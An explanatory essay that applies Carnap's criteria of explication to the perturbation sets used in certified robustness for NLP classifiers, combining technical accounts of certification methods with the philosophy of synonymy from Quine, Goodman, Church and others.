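# Carnap's criteria of adequacy applied to perturbation sets for certified NLP robustness

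## What are a robustness certificate, a perturbation set and an explication?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, puts a text and every rewording of it in a specified set into the same category. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, call this set the perturbation set. It has an exact membership rule and stands in for the much looser everyday idea of saying the same thing in other words. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) called the replacement of a loose concept by a more exact one an explication. He proposed four criteria for judging the result, which can also be used to judge perturbation sets: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

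A classifier labels this twenty-word film review positive: "A slow start, but the acting is wonderful and the ending moved me; I would happily watch this film again." Replacing "film" with "movie", or "wonderful" with "superb", barely changes the meaning, and most people would expect the label to stay the same.

Classifiers often fail to meet that expectation. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One network labelled a review negative when its writer had "finally found" a worse movie, but positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Large language models have the same weakness. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can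 flip the model's label. This second change is less clearly a mistake than the first, because "polite" is fainter praise than "thoughtful" and a reader might fairly think less of the airline.

### The certificate and the set it covers

Write x for the original review, f for the classifier, f(x) for the label it gives, and S(x) for the perturbation set, the collection of altered texts over which the label has to stay the same. A certificate is then a proof of the statement

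f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, state their goal in this form and add that the shared label must be correct. Their S(x) is a synonym-substitution set. In their set, each word of x has a list of up to eight substitutes that lie close to it in a numerical model of vocabulary, and S(x) contains every text formed by keeping each word or replacing it with one from its list.

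Such sets grow very fast as texts get longer. Suppose that each of the twenty words in the film review has five substitutes, although "the" and "a" would probably have fewer. Each position then has six options, including the original word, and the choices are independent. The set therefore contains 6^20 texts, about 3.7 × 10^15. A classifier that read a million texts a second would need about 116 years to read them all. If only ten of the twenty words had substitutes, there would be about 60 million texts and a computer could try them all, but real reviews are much longer. In the sets that Jia and colleagues used, the median IMDB review has 10^31 variants and the largest count is 10^271.

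Certifying therefore differs from testing on a sample of rewordings. A tester can draw variants at random or run an attack, which is a program that searches for a variant the classifier gets wrong. One such variant refutes the statement above. Finding none establishes little, because even a million variants of the film review make up only about one 3.7-billionth of the total, and the classifier may get one of the others wrong. A certificate covers all of them.

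A proof can cover a set too large to list. For example, suppose a toy classifier gives each word a score, adds the twenty scores, and answers "positive" when the total is above zero. We can find the lowest total in S(x) by adding the lowest score available at each position, which requires checking only 120 scores. If that total is above zero, the classifier labels all 3.7 × 10^15 variants positive.

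Real networks do more than add, since the effect of one word depends on its neighbours, so Jia and colleagues work with ranges. A network represents each word by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. For each number, they record the smallest and largest value among the permitted substitutes, and these ranges form a box around the substitutes. They then carry the ranges through the network layer by layer, which is called interval bound propagation, to get a range that contains every output the set could produce. If the whole range is positive, the review is certified. The method never certifies a review wrongly, but it can fail to certify a robust one, because the box also contains points that correspond to no word. These points may make the final range cross zero even when every actual variant gets the right label, so a missing certificate is not evidence that a harmful variant exists.

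Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly in every variant. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, because an attack may miss a variant that the classifier gets wrong. Jia and colleagues report both for the same type of network on IMDB, and the gap between them depends heavily on training. After training on extra, randomly reworded reviews, the network kept the right label on 35.2% of test reviews under attack, but certificates covered only 0.3%, so the true share could lie anywhere between. After training that aimed directly at small output ranges, the two figures were 75.0% and 74.2%, a gap of only 0.8 percentage points.

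The literature does not always distinguish the two measures. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions to sort by topic, but in their results this number is accuracy under a single attack. They drew 1,000 test texts that the network already labelled correctly, let the attack try to change each label, and counted the texts whose labels stayed the same. They describe the attack as taking its substitutes from HowNet, a lexical database, whereas the lists in their definition of S(x) come from distances between embeddings. The network labels only 63.3% of unaltered test texts correctly, so 90.7% of those is roughly 57% of all texts. The defence may well be a good one, and the paper does prove a bound on how far substitutions can move the network's output, but it does not report how many texts have labels secured by that bound.

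Some certificates hold only with a stated high probability. Wang and colleagues use such certificates for large language models, which are too big, and often too closed to outsiders, for methods that track every layer. Their procedure makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the model classify each copy, and takes a majority vote. With probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small error rate chosen in advance, no change to up to a given number of words alters the result of the vote.

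### What the proof leaves out

All of these proofs concern S(x), but the people who rely on a classifier care about rewordings that mean the same as the original. The mathematics does not guarantee that these two sets are the same.

A perturbation set can differ from the set of texts that preserve the original's meaning in two ways. First, it can contain false members, which are texts that change the meaning. In the film review, the list of substitutes for "moved" might include "relocated", since the two are synonyms in other contexts, and the set would then contain "the ending relocated me". Second, it can have missing rewordings, which preserve the meaning but lie outside the set, so a certificate does not cover them. Most readers would accept "It starts slowly, but the cast is superb, the finale got to me, and I'd gladly see it again" as the same review in other words, but word-for-word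 substitution cannot produce it because the number and order of the words have changed.

The formal statement in *CluCERT* shows how much the two can differ. Its set contains every text that differs from the original in at most a given number of words, whatever the new words are. Even with a limit of one word, the set for the film review includes the version in which the acting is "dreadful". A certificate over that set would prove that the classifier gives this version the same label as the original, when it should give a different one. Wang and colleagues do use synonyms and a check on meaning when they generate the random copies for the vote, but they include neither restriction in the definition of what the proof covers.

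Some methods certify a geometric region in the space of embeddings instead of a list of texts. Casadio (2024), in *NLP Verification*, uses the term "embedding gap" for a related mismatch, between such a region and the meaning of the sentences it is supposed to represent. Jia and colleagues call robustness of the kind they prove "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a model that truly understands language. Calling it necessary assumes that the set contains few false members, because a model that understood the film review perfectly would have to change its answer on some of the false ones.

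### Explication in two steps

A perturbation set thus replaces an inexact concept with an exact one. Carnap gave his fullest account of this kind of replacement in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he applied it to the word "probability". He called the inexact concept the explicandum and the exact one the explicatum. Here the explicandum is meaning-preserving rewording and the explicatum is membership in S(x).

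Österblom's doctoral thesis, *Broadening Explication* (2025), describes the two steps of the method. The first is to clarify the explicandum. No exact definition is available yet (otherwise nobody would need an explication), so the speaker gives examples of what they do and do not mean. Carnap might say that by "salt" he means the stuff in the kitchen and not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. Or he might say that he means "true" as it applies to statements and reports, not as in "true friend" or "true democracy". He thought that philosophers very often skip this step and go straight to asking what causality or justice is.

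The second step is to specify the explicatum by giving explicit rules for its use and, where possible, a definition. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, stresses that these rules use the vocabulary of the theory that will use the new concept, while the clarification in the first step does not. For rewordings, the formula for S(x) belongs to the second step, and it is easy to write it before completing the first. Bouri and colleagues state the aim "to preserve semantic consistency" and give the formula in the same sentence.

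Carnap's best-known illustration is the word "fish". In its older everyday use, it covered roughly the animals that live in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls "piscis" to distinguish it. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, so it excludes whales and seals, which ordinary speakers had counted as clear cases of fish. Zoologists could have stayed closer to common usage by defining a wider concept that included whales, but animals that merely share a habitat have few other properties in common. The members of piscis have many, so biologists can state far more general truths about them.

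Österblom doubts Carnap's assumption that the wider concept could have been just as exact, because many animals spend part of their lives in the sea and part on land. If Österblom is right, the zoologists gained exactness as well as general truths when they excluded whales.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats an example from astronomy as largely unproblematic. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

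### The four criteria

Carnap's criteria apply to the explicatum from the second step. Similarity requires that people can use the explicatum in most cases where they have so far used the explicandum. Exactness requires explicit rules of use that make the explicatum less vague than the explicandum and connect it to other well-defined concepts. Fruitfulness requires that the explicatum support many general statements, which are empirical laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical. Simplicity requires that the definition and the laws that use it be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

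All four criteria are matters of degree. On similarity, Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", as in the whale example. In Brun's summary, an explicatum is adequate when it meets the criteria to a sufficient degree, and what counts as sufficient depends on its role in the theory. Several explicata of one concept may be adequate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, adds that they can coexist for different purposes.

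So nobody can show that a perturbation set is the correct one. Carnap's reason was that the explicandum is inexact, which leaves no exact standard for judging the replacement right or wrong. One can only ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival. A set that works well for sorting film reviews may be useless for sorting insurance claims, where the difference between "stolen" and "lost" determines who pays.

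P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication fails to solve the problem one started with and merely "change[s] the subject". The same objection could be made to a robustness certificate, since a user who asks whether rewording can flip the label receives a theorem about lists of substitutes. Carnap replied that the original question is often difficult because ordinary words are vague, and that a sharper concept can serve the old purpose better. For example, giving tomorrow's expected temperature communicates more than saying it will be "very hot". That defence works for temperature because the number is what people wanted to know when they asked about the heat. It works for a perturbation set only to the extent that S(x) contains the rewordings the user was worried about, which is a question of fact that the proof cannot settle.

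Researchers still apply the criteria to formal definitions. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) assesses six definitions of intelligence against all four criteria and finds predictive ability the strongest candidate. Chen then adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, because prediction alone does not explain the link to behaviour. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) ask whether the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time are a good explicatum of the problems it can feasibly solve. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Ladha, Luo and Tian judge the proposal plausible but not conclusive, partly because what counts as feasible varies by field.

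Nobody seems to have applied Carnap's criteria to perturbation sets. A search of preprints and another of the wider web found no examples, though two searches are weak evidence that none exist. The closest work they found was *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), which applies similarity, exactness and fruitfulness to the explanations that accompany a system's output. If there is no direct application, any verdict on how well a perturbation set meets the criteria is an inference from measurements and proofs that robustness researchers produced for other reasons.

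## What does "the same meaning in other words" cover before it is made exact?

People who ask for the same meaning in other words may want to keep the facts, the request, the tone, or only what matters for some decision. Carnap's first step is to clarify which of these they mean before anyone writes a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this clarification should also single out a context and a purpose.

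### What a rewording can keep

A rewording can keep the truth conditions of the original, so that both texts are true in exactly the same circumstances, as with "The film lasts two hours" and "The film lasts 120 minutes". In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) calls this part of meaning cognitive and describes it roughly as the part that matters for determining truth. He sets aside emphasis, emotional associations and motivational effects, although he grants that they may affect a listener strongly. W. V. Quine makes the same distinction in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), remarking that no two expressions are synonymous if synonymy requires identical psychological associations or "poetic quality".

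Preserving what a speaker is asking or doing is different from preserving literal meaning. Taken literally, "Could you tell me when the film starts?" asks about the listener's abilities, while "When does the film start?" asks about a time. A cinema's help line should still treat them alike, because both callers want to know the time. Conversely, "You will leave at six" can be a prediction or an order. Leaving at six would fulfil either one, but "I predict that you will leave at six" rewords only the prediction.

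Tone and emphasis can change while the facts stay the same. "The start is slow, but the acting is wonderful" and "The acting is wonderful, but the start is slow" report the same two facts about a film. Most readers would expect a higher rating from the reviewer who ends on the acting.

Finally, someone may care only about what matters for one task. A program that sorts texts by topic should put "The acting is wonderful" and "The acting is dreadful" in the same category, since both are about films, even though they express opposite opinions. A program that sorts emails by politeness should separate "Send me the form" from "Would you please send me the form?", even though they make the same request and differ only in tone.

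A rewording has to keep some of the original's content as well as its correct label. If the same label were enough, the perturbation set for one positive film review would contain every positive film review that anyone could write. A certificate for that single review would then prove that the classifier labels all of them correctly, so robustness to rewording would mean perfect accuracy on positive reviews.

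### Clear cases, clear non-cases and the ones between

For a classifier of film reviews, a reasonable clarification is that a rewording can change the choice and order of words but must keep what the reviewer reports about the film and how strongly they recommend it. In the review with the slow start and the wonderful acting, replacing "film" with "movie" and ending with "I'd gladly see it again" are both clear cases of rewording.

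Changing "I would happily watch this film again" to "I would hardly watch this film again" clearly changes the meaning, despite the similar spelling. So does changing "the acting is wonderful and the ending moved me" to "the ending is wonderful and the acting moved me", although the words are exactly the same.

Other changes are hard to classify. "The ending made me cry" adds a detail that "the ending moved me" leaves open. "The acting is very good" is slightly weaker praise than "the acting is wonderful". A summary that leaves out the slow start follows from the original but does not imply it. People who agree on the clear cases may still disagree about these.

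Borderline cases remain even if we consider only truth conditions. In *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, the logician Alonzo Church (1954) needed an English phrase synonymous with "fortnight" and found that dictionaries either did not settle the choice between "a period of fourteen days" and "a period of two weeks" or differed from one another. Church thought that the two phrases differ in meaning and that people overlook this because everyone knows the multiplication table. He chose "fourteen days" and admitted that the choice was arbitrary, or at best plausible.

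Whether a swap preserves meaning also depends on the sentence around it. "The plot was hard to follow" and "The plot was difficult to follow" mean the same, but "The seats were hard" and "The seats were difficult" do not. Similarly, Quine notes that "unmarried man" can replace "bachelor" in most sentences, but not in "bachelor of arts". He suggests treating such phrases as single indivisible words, and notes that this requires a prior idea of what a word is. This does little for "hard", because "the seats were hard" is not a fixed phrase that a dictionary could list. A reader has to work out from the sentence which sense of "hard" is meant, so a single list of substitutes for the word is not enough.

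### Does the similarity criterion presuppose synonymy?

Carnap's similarity criterion can become circular when applied to meaning-preserving rewording, because sameness of meaning is the concept being explicated. If "similar to the old concept" means "synonymous with it", anyone who applies the criterion already needs an account of synonymy. Biologists did not have this problem when they replaced "fish" with a narrower concept, since they could ask how close the new concept was to the old one without a theory of sameness of meaning.

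Quine's early description of explication leads to this circle. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* he says that any word worth explicating has some "favored contexts", whole sentences or phrases that are already clear enough to be useful. An explication preserves the word's use in these contexts and sharpens it elsewhere. The new definition need not be synonymous with the old word, but each of these contexts, taken as a whole, has to keep its meaning when the definition replaces the word. Quine concludes that explication depends on pre-existing synonymies.

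Suppose the similarity criterion required a sentence about a perturbation set S(x) to be synonymous with the ordinary sentence it replaces. In a favoured context, the ordinary sentence might be "The version with 'movie' says the same as the version with 'film'," and its replacement would be "The version with 'movie' is in S(x)." These sentences are clearly not synonymous, since only the second is about a set that a researcher defined. Every perturbation set would therefore fail the criterion, and we could not establish the failure without relying on sameness of meaning, the concept we set out to replace.

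Quine later gave a more practical reading. Brun reports that in *Word and Object* (1960) Quine asked only that people be able to use the explicatum in place of the explicandum in the relevant contexts. Which contexts are relevant depends on what the new concept is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for Quine "explication is elimination", whereas Carnap was content to keep an old concept alongside its replacement wherever it was still useful.

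Brun argues that Carnap always meant similarity in this practical sense. The evidence is Carnap's 1963 statement that the explicatum "is to be used for the same purpose as the explicandum", together with his examples. The case of the whales shows that the old and new concepts need not apply to the same things. Other explicata are wider than the concepts they replace. In physics, for example, an object at rest has a velocity, namely zero.

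The clearest example comes from arithmetic, where mathematicians have defined the number two both as {{∅}} and as {∅, {∅}} (∅ is the set with no members). These sets are different, so the number two cannot be identical to both, yet either can be used in its place. Brun infers that similarity cannot in general mean applying to the same things, let alone synonymy. Carnap did allow that some projects may demand synonymy. Brun treats these as limiting cases, in which the new concept is exactly as vague as the old one.

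I see no circularity in the practical reading. On that reading, the question is whether S(x) can do the job for which people wanted the idea of rewording, such as helping an insurer find out whether a claimant's choice of words could change a decision. Someone still has to recognise that particular texts are rewordings of the original, but they can do this without a definition of synonymy, just as people could recognise a herring as a fish before biology had defined one. There must, however, be a sameness of meaning to recognise, and Quine doubted that too.

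### Is there a fact about sameness of meaning?

In Quine's view, a dictionary entry cannot be what makes two expressions synonymous. A lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting a synonymy that already existed in people's usage. The same holds for any list of substitutes that a researcher takes from a lexical database.

Quine therefore looked for a test that does not already rely on the idea of synonymy. One candidate test counts two expressions as synonymous if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true. In a language without words such as "necessarily", this test is too weak. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning, but perhaps they apply to exactly the same animals, in which case they would pass the test. Adding "necessarily" makes the test stricter, since nothing in the meaning of the words requires a creature with a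 heart to have kidneys. But Quine argued that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand truth by virtue of meaning, which he had explained in terms of synonymy.

Nelson Goodman's *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) reaches a more definite conclusion, that two words can be alike in meaning to varying degrees but never have the same meaning. "Centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing, yet they differ in meaning. Goodman explained the difference through compounds, since some pictures are centaur-pictures and not unicorn-pictures. He proposed that two words have the same meaning only if they apply to the same things and all the compounds formed from them in parallel ways do too. He argued that no two words meet this condition, because for any pair one can construct a phrase like "a film that is not a movie", which counts as a film-description but not as a movie-description.

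Goodman's argument depends on compounds that classify phrases by the words in them, so a critic can reply that it shows a difference between the words, not their meanings. If the argument succeeds, exact sameness of meaning is useless as a standard for rewording, because no rewording would meet it. Anyone who builds a perturbation set would then have to state how much difference in meaning is acceptable for their purpose.

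Carnap replied to Quine in 1955 that claims about meaning are ordinary empirical hypotheses, which a linguist can test on speakers. He quoted Quine's remark that, without a definition of synonymy, "we have nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". Carnap imagined two linguists studying a German speaker called Karl. One translates "Pferd" as "horse", the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, the linguists can't settle the disagreement by asking Karl about actual animals. But they can describe an animal like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or point to a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". If Karl says no, that is evidence for "horse".

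Carnap generalises from this test to define a word's intension for a speaker as the general condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker at a given time if they have the same intension for that speaker at that time. This definition makes synonymy relative to a person, so "film" and "movie" could be synonyms for one reviewer but not for another who keeps "film" for serious cinema.

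The test also reveals vagueness. Karl has no trouble deciding which living animals are human, but he may have no answer about a creature halfway between a man and a dog, because he has never needed one. Carnap concludes that the meaning Karl gives the word "is not quite clear even to himself".

For whole sentences, Carnap points to questionnaires by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. Naess gave people pairs of sentences in a stated context and asked whether both expressed the same assertion, or whether they could imagine accepting one and rejecting the other. This is close to asking whether one text rewords another, and researchers who collect human ratings of rewordings ask similar questions.

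Carnap's reply is convincing within its scope. The linguist who translates "Pferd" as "horse or unicorn" has made a mistake that Karl's answers can expose, so a translation can be right or wrong. But Carnap's method covers only cognitive meaning, and mainly words for observable things. It can't be used to check whether a rewording keeps a request or a tone, and it yields no single answer where speakers hesitate or disagree.

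Carnap also discussed a robot that uses language. An investigator who has the robot's blueprint can calculate how it would respond to any description, without questioning it case by case. Carnap considered this method more powerful than observing behaviour because it can give a general answer, but he added that nobody could yet apply it to the human nervous system. Similarly, in certification, researchers can prove how a classifier responds to every text in S(x), but they can find out which of those texts mean the same as the original only by asking people.

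### Carnap's own explicatum: intensional isomorphism

Carnap had already proposed an exact replacement for sameness of meaning. It starts from an idea that Carnap, in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), calls L-equivalence, where "L" stands for "logical". Consider a tiny language with two basic sentences: A, "the acting is wonderful", and E, "the ending is moving". A state-description is a complete list that contains, for each basic sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Here there are four:

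- A and E
- A and not-E
- not-A and E
- not-A and not-E

Two sentences are L-equivalent if they hold in exactly the same state-descriptions. "A and E" is L-equivalent to "E and A" because both hold only in the first state-description in the list.

L-equivalence captures sameness of truth conditions, but it is too coarse to capture sameness of meaning. "The acting is wonderful or it is not" and "The ending is moving or it is not" both hold in all four state-descriptions, so they are L-equivalent even though they concern different things. The problem is most serious in reports of belief. *Semantics*, another supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explains that replacing a sentence with an L-equivalent one can turn a true report of someone's belief into a false one. All logical truths are L-equivalent, but a person may believe a simple one without believing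 a complicated one.

Carnap's solution was to compare the parts of sentences as well as the wholes. In his book, he defines two sentences as intensionally isomorphic if they have the same construction and each part of one is L-equivalent to the corresponding part of the other (quoted in Rattan and Durand, 2022, *Mates and the hierarchy*). The two logical truths about the film have the same construction, "X or not X", but they are not intensionally isomorphic because A is not L-equivalent to E.

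Word-by-word substitution has a similar form. It keeps the sentence's construction and replaces words one position at a time, but each new word only has to be on a list of near words, whereas Carnap requires logical equivalence. The table compares these two relations with sameness of truth conditions on four pairs of phrases. The comparison assumes that "film" and "movie" are L-equivalent and that a fortnight is by definition fourteen days.

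| Pair | Same truth conditions | Intensionally isomorphic | Reachable by word-by-word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a good film" / "a good movie" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "movie" is on the list |
| "the acting is wonderful and the ending is moving" / "the ending is moving and the acting is wonderful" | Yes | No | No |
| "less than a fortnight" / "less than a period of fourteen days" | Yes | No | No |
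| "the seats were hard" / "the seats were difficult" | No | No | Yes, if "difficult" is on the list |

Both relations miss ordinary rewordings that change the order or number of words. Carnap was this strict because he wanted to be able to swap equivalent expressions in a report of belief without changing whether the report is true. A film classifier rarely needs so strict a relation, so word-by-word substitution has the same restriction without Carnap's reason for it.

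The false members, by contrast, come from replacing logical equivalence with nearness. If one word is logically equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first is equivalent to the third. This does not hold for nearness, because small differences add up. Five mild substitutions turn the review into "A gentle start, but the acting is good and the ending touched me; I would willingly see this film again." A reader might accept each change on its own, but the result is noticeably less enthusiastic than the original.

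### Mates's objection

Even perfect synonyms may not be interchangeable everywhere. Benson Mates raised this problem for Carnap in *Synonymity* (1950), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* explains it with the words "lawyer" and "attorney". Assume that they are synonyms, and compare two statements:

- (a) Whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
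- (b) Whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

The statements differ only by a swap of synonyms, so they are intensionally isomorphic. "Nobody doubts that (a)" is true, but "Nobody doubts that (b)" is false, because some philosophers think a person could believe the one thing about lawyers without believing the other about attorneys. These longer sentences are also isomorphic, yet they differ in truth, so isomorphism does not guarantee sameness of meaning. The philosophers who doubt (b) need not be right, since their doubt alone produces the counterexample.

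Hilary Putnam responded in *Synonymity, and the Analysis of Belief Sentences* (1954) by making Carnap's relation stricter. He held that a sentence's meaning depends on its logical structure as well as on the meanings of its parts, and that this structure includes which words are repeated. Statement (a) uses "lawyers" twice where (b) uses two different words, so they have different structures and Mates's argument fails. "Lawyers are wealthy" and "Attorneys are wealthy" remain synonymous, because neither repeats a word.

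Church wanted to keep free substitution of synonyms and changed the definition in other ways. He first replaced L-equivalence between words with synonymy because of an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Let P apply to a whole number n when n is less than 3, and let Q apply to n when some positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If the theorem is true, as Wiles later proved, P and Q apply to the same numbers as a matter of logic. But someone who has not seen a proof might believe that Q applies to a number that is not less than 3, without believing that some number less than 3 is not less than 3. Church also allowed a single word to replace a synonymous phrase, so the two phrases about a fortnight count as the same.

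These changes raise the worry about circularity again, because Church's definition of sameness of meaning for sentences assumes synonymy for words. This is not a problem in a constructed language, whose designers can stipulate which words are synonymous. English has no such rules, and Church acknowledged that treating it as if it did was contrary to fact. Like Church with "fortnight", a researcher who writes a synonym list for English has to decide whether words are synonymous when usage doesn't settle the question.

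Church answered Mates with an argument from translation. German has no single word for "fortnight", so "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" receive the same German translation. If we rewrite (a) and (b) with these expressions, both translate into the same German sentence, and the claim that Mates doubts (b) but not (a) becomes a contradiction in German. Church concluded that Mates did not really doubt (b), but had confused it with the claim about English words that whoever fits the description "believes that it lasted less than a fortnight" also fits the description with "a period of fourteen days" in place of "a fortnight".

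The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that this does not remove the doubt, because anyone who knows English can move from the claim about words back to the claim about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this objection because the move also requires knowing what the word means in English. But it concedes that Church never explained how someone who understands both words could doubt even the claim about words.

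If Church is right, synonyms are interchangeable in reports of belief, and only texts that mention particular words, such as "She spelled 'film' with two l's", need special treatment. If Putnam is right, a word that occurs twice has to change in both places or in neither. Word-by-word substitution, which chooses a replacement independently at each position, follows neither rule. It can turn "A deal is a deal", used to tell someone to keep a promise, into "A deal is an agreement", used only to explain a word.

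## How are the sets of permitted rewordings built?

A program that certifies thousands of texts has to build a perturbation set for each one, so it needs a rule it can apply without asking people what the text means. Some rules swap words using lists of substitutes, while others allow any changes up to a fixed number. Researchers also draw regions around a text's embedding or collect paraphrases from a language model. All of these methods can start from the twenty-word review that calls a film's start slow and its acting wonderful.

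### Swapping words from lists

Write S(wᵢ) for the list of permitted words at position i of a text, including the original word wᵢ. A synonym-substitution set is then what mathematicians call the product of the lists:

S(x) = S(w₁) × S(w₂) × … × S(wₙ)

Jia and colleagues illustrate the rule with the phrase "made one of the best films". They give two substitutes for "made" ("accomplished" and "delivered"), four for "best" ("better", "finest", "nicest" and "good") and three for "films" ("movies", "film" and "cinema"). The other three words have none. The set therefore has 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 5 × 4 = 60 members, including "delivered one of the better movies".

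The formula is the same whatever the lists contain, so most decisions about meaning are made when choosing the lists. One source is WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. In "the ending moved me", "moved" means stirred someone's feelings, but WordNet also has synonyms for "move" in the sense of changing place. A program that takes substitutes from every sense will include both kinds, so it has to identify the right sense first to exclude the others.

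A simpler method is to check only grammar. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) took synonym pairs from PPDB, a paraphrase database, and filtered them by part of speech. This filter can stop a noun from replacing a verb, but it kept the pair "loudly" and "aloud", which are both adverbs. The perturbation set for a film review containing "fails loudly in execution" includes a version with "fails aloud".

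Other lists come from distances between word embeddings. Ordinary embeddings place words near each other when people use them in similar sentences, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" can end up close together. Counter-fitting adjusts the embeddings to pull known synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jia and colleagues use a counter-fitted vocabulary of 50,000 words and take up to eight nearest neighbours of each word within a maximum distance.

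A word outside that vocabulary has no substitutes. A classifier could therefore get certificates by relying on rare words that the rule never changes, and those certificates would provide little evidence of how it handles rewording. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues delete all such words from the film reviews before classification, so their certificates for film reviews apply to slightly shortened texts.

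They also considered a simpler design, which would group neighbouring words and have the classifier treat each group as a single word, making it robust automatically. But linking each word to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on, put 19,122 of the 50,000 words into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours at all. Giving each word its own list avoids the giant group.

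This design is still in use. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) takes the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 and forms the product, as do Bouri and colleagues (2026). Both papers present this as Jia and colleagues' setting but report measuring distance in GloVe, a standard set of embeddings without the counter-fitting adjustment. Jia and colleagues used GloVe only as input to the classifier. The newer papers may just be describing their method loosely, but if they did measure distance in GloVe, the lists could contain antonyms, and a distance of 0.5 would not mean the same thing as in the earlier work.

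A masked language model, a network trained to fill gaps in text, can also supply substitutes. A program hides a word and takes the model's likely replacements. Given "the ending ___ me", the model is unlikely to suggest "relocated", because that word doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. But given "the acting is ___", it may well suggest both "superb" and "dreadful", because both fit the gap and the model has no information about which opinion the reviewer held.

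### Checking a substitute against its sentence

A list from a database or an embedding takes no account of the sentence around the word. Jia and colleagues add a filter that does. For each candidate, a language model estimates the probability of a passage containing the word and up to six words on either side, first with the original word and then with the substitute. The substitute stays on the list if

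log P(passage with substitute) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5.

If these are natural logarithms, the new passage has to be at least 1/148 as probable as the old one, since e⁵ is about 148. For "moved" in the film review, the passage runs from "acting" to "watch this". "The ending relocated me" would probably fail the test because hardly anyone writes it. "The acting is dreadful" could easily pass, since the filter measures how natural a passage is and people often write that about films. The filter can therefore remove substitutes that fit the wrong sense of a word, but counter-fitting has to keep antonyms off the list.

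Jia and colleagues apply the filter only when they test a classifier. They train it against the unfiltered lists so that it does not adapt to the quirks of one language model.

They also fix all the lists of substitutes in advance, using the original text. The earlier attack they started from changed one word at a time and recomputed the lists after each change. It could replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from the original meaning, and the texts it could reach depended on the order of the changes. With fixed lists, each word can be replaced only by a substitute for the original word.

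The product rule permits every combination of individually approved substitutes, and nobody checks the combinations. In "watch this film again", changing "watch" to "see" is harmless, and so is changing "film" to "picture". Making both changes gives "see this picture again", which sounds like a remark about a photograph.

### Limiting the number of changes

One way to restrain such combinations is to limit how many words can change. Huang and colleagues train with at most three substitutions and test with limits from one to six. Suppose again that every word in the twenty-word review has five substitutes. With at most three changes, the number of texts is

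1 + 20 × 5 + 190 × 5² + 1,140 × 5³ = 147,351,

where 190 and 1,140 are the numbers of ways to choose two and three positions out of twenty. Without the limit there were about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A computer could check the smaller set text by text.

The same authors also limit the number of typing errors, and they allow each letter to change into only one particular neighbour on the keyboard. The review "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so there are 26 versions with one error, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. None of these is a paraphrase in the usual sense, although a reader would recognise the original sentence in most of them.

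Other methods, such as that of Wang and colleagues, keep a limit of k words but drop the lists, so any word can replace any other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a limit of one, the film review has about a million variants. With a limit of three it has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, nearly forty times as many as the product of the lists. This larger set still does not contain the product, which includes texts in which all twenty words have changed.

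This rule comes from a proof method that hides words at random, and it does not require a rewording to preserve meaning. If the mask covers every word where the two texts differ, the masked copies are identical whether the hidden word was "superb" or "dreadful", so the proof does not need a list of synonyms.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless fill the gaps with similar words, which they collect from WordNet, embedding neighbours and specialist vocabularies. If their method masked 40% of the film review, the proportion in their small example, it would keep twelve words and replace the other eight. The method makes 1,000 altered copies of each text and discards those that a language model rates as too dissimilar from the original. It then groups the rest by embedding and takes the vote only within the largest group. Looking up synonyms is quicker than generating replacements with a large language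 model, and the whole procedure ran about 6.8 times faster than an earlier one that used such a model.

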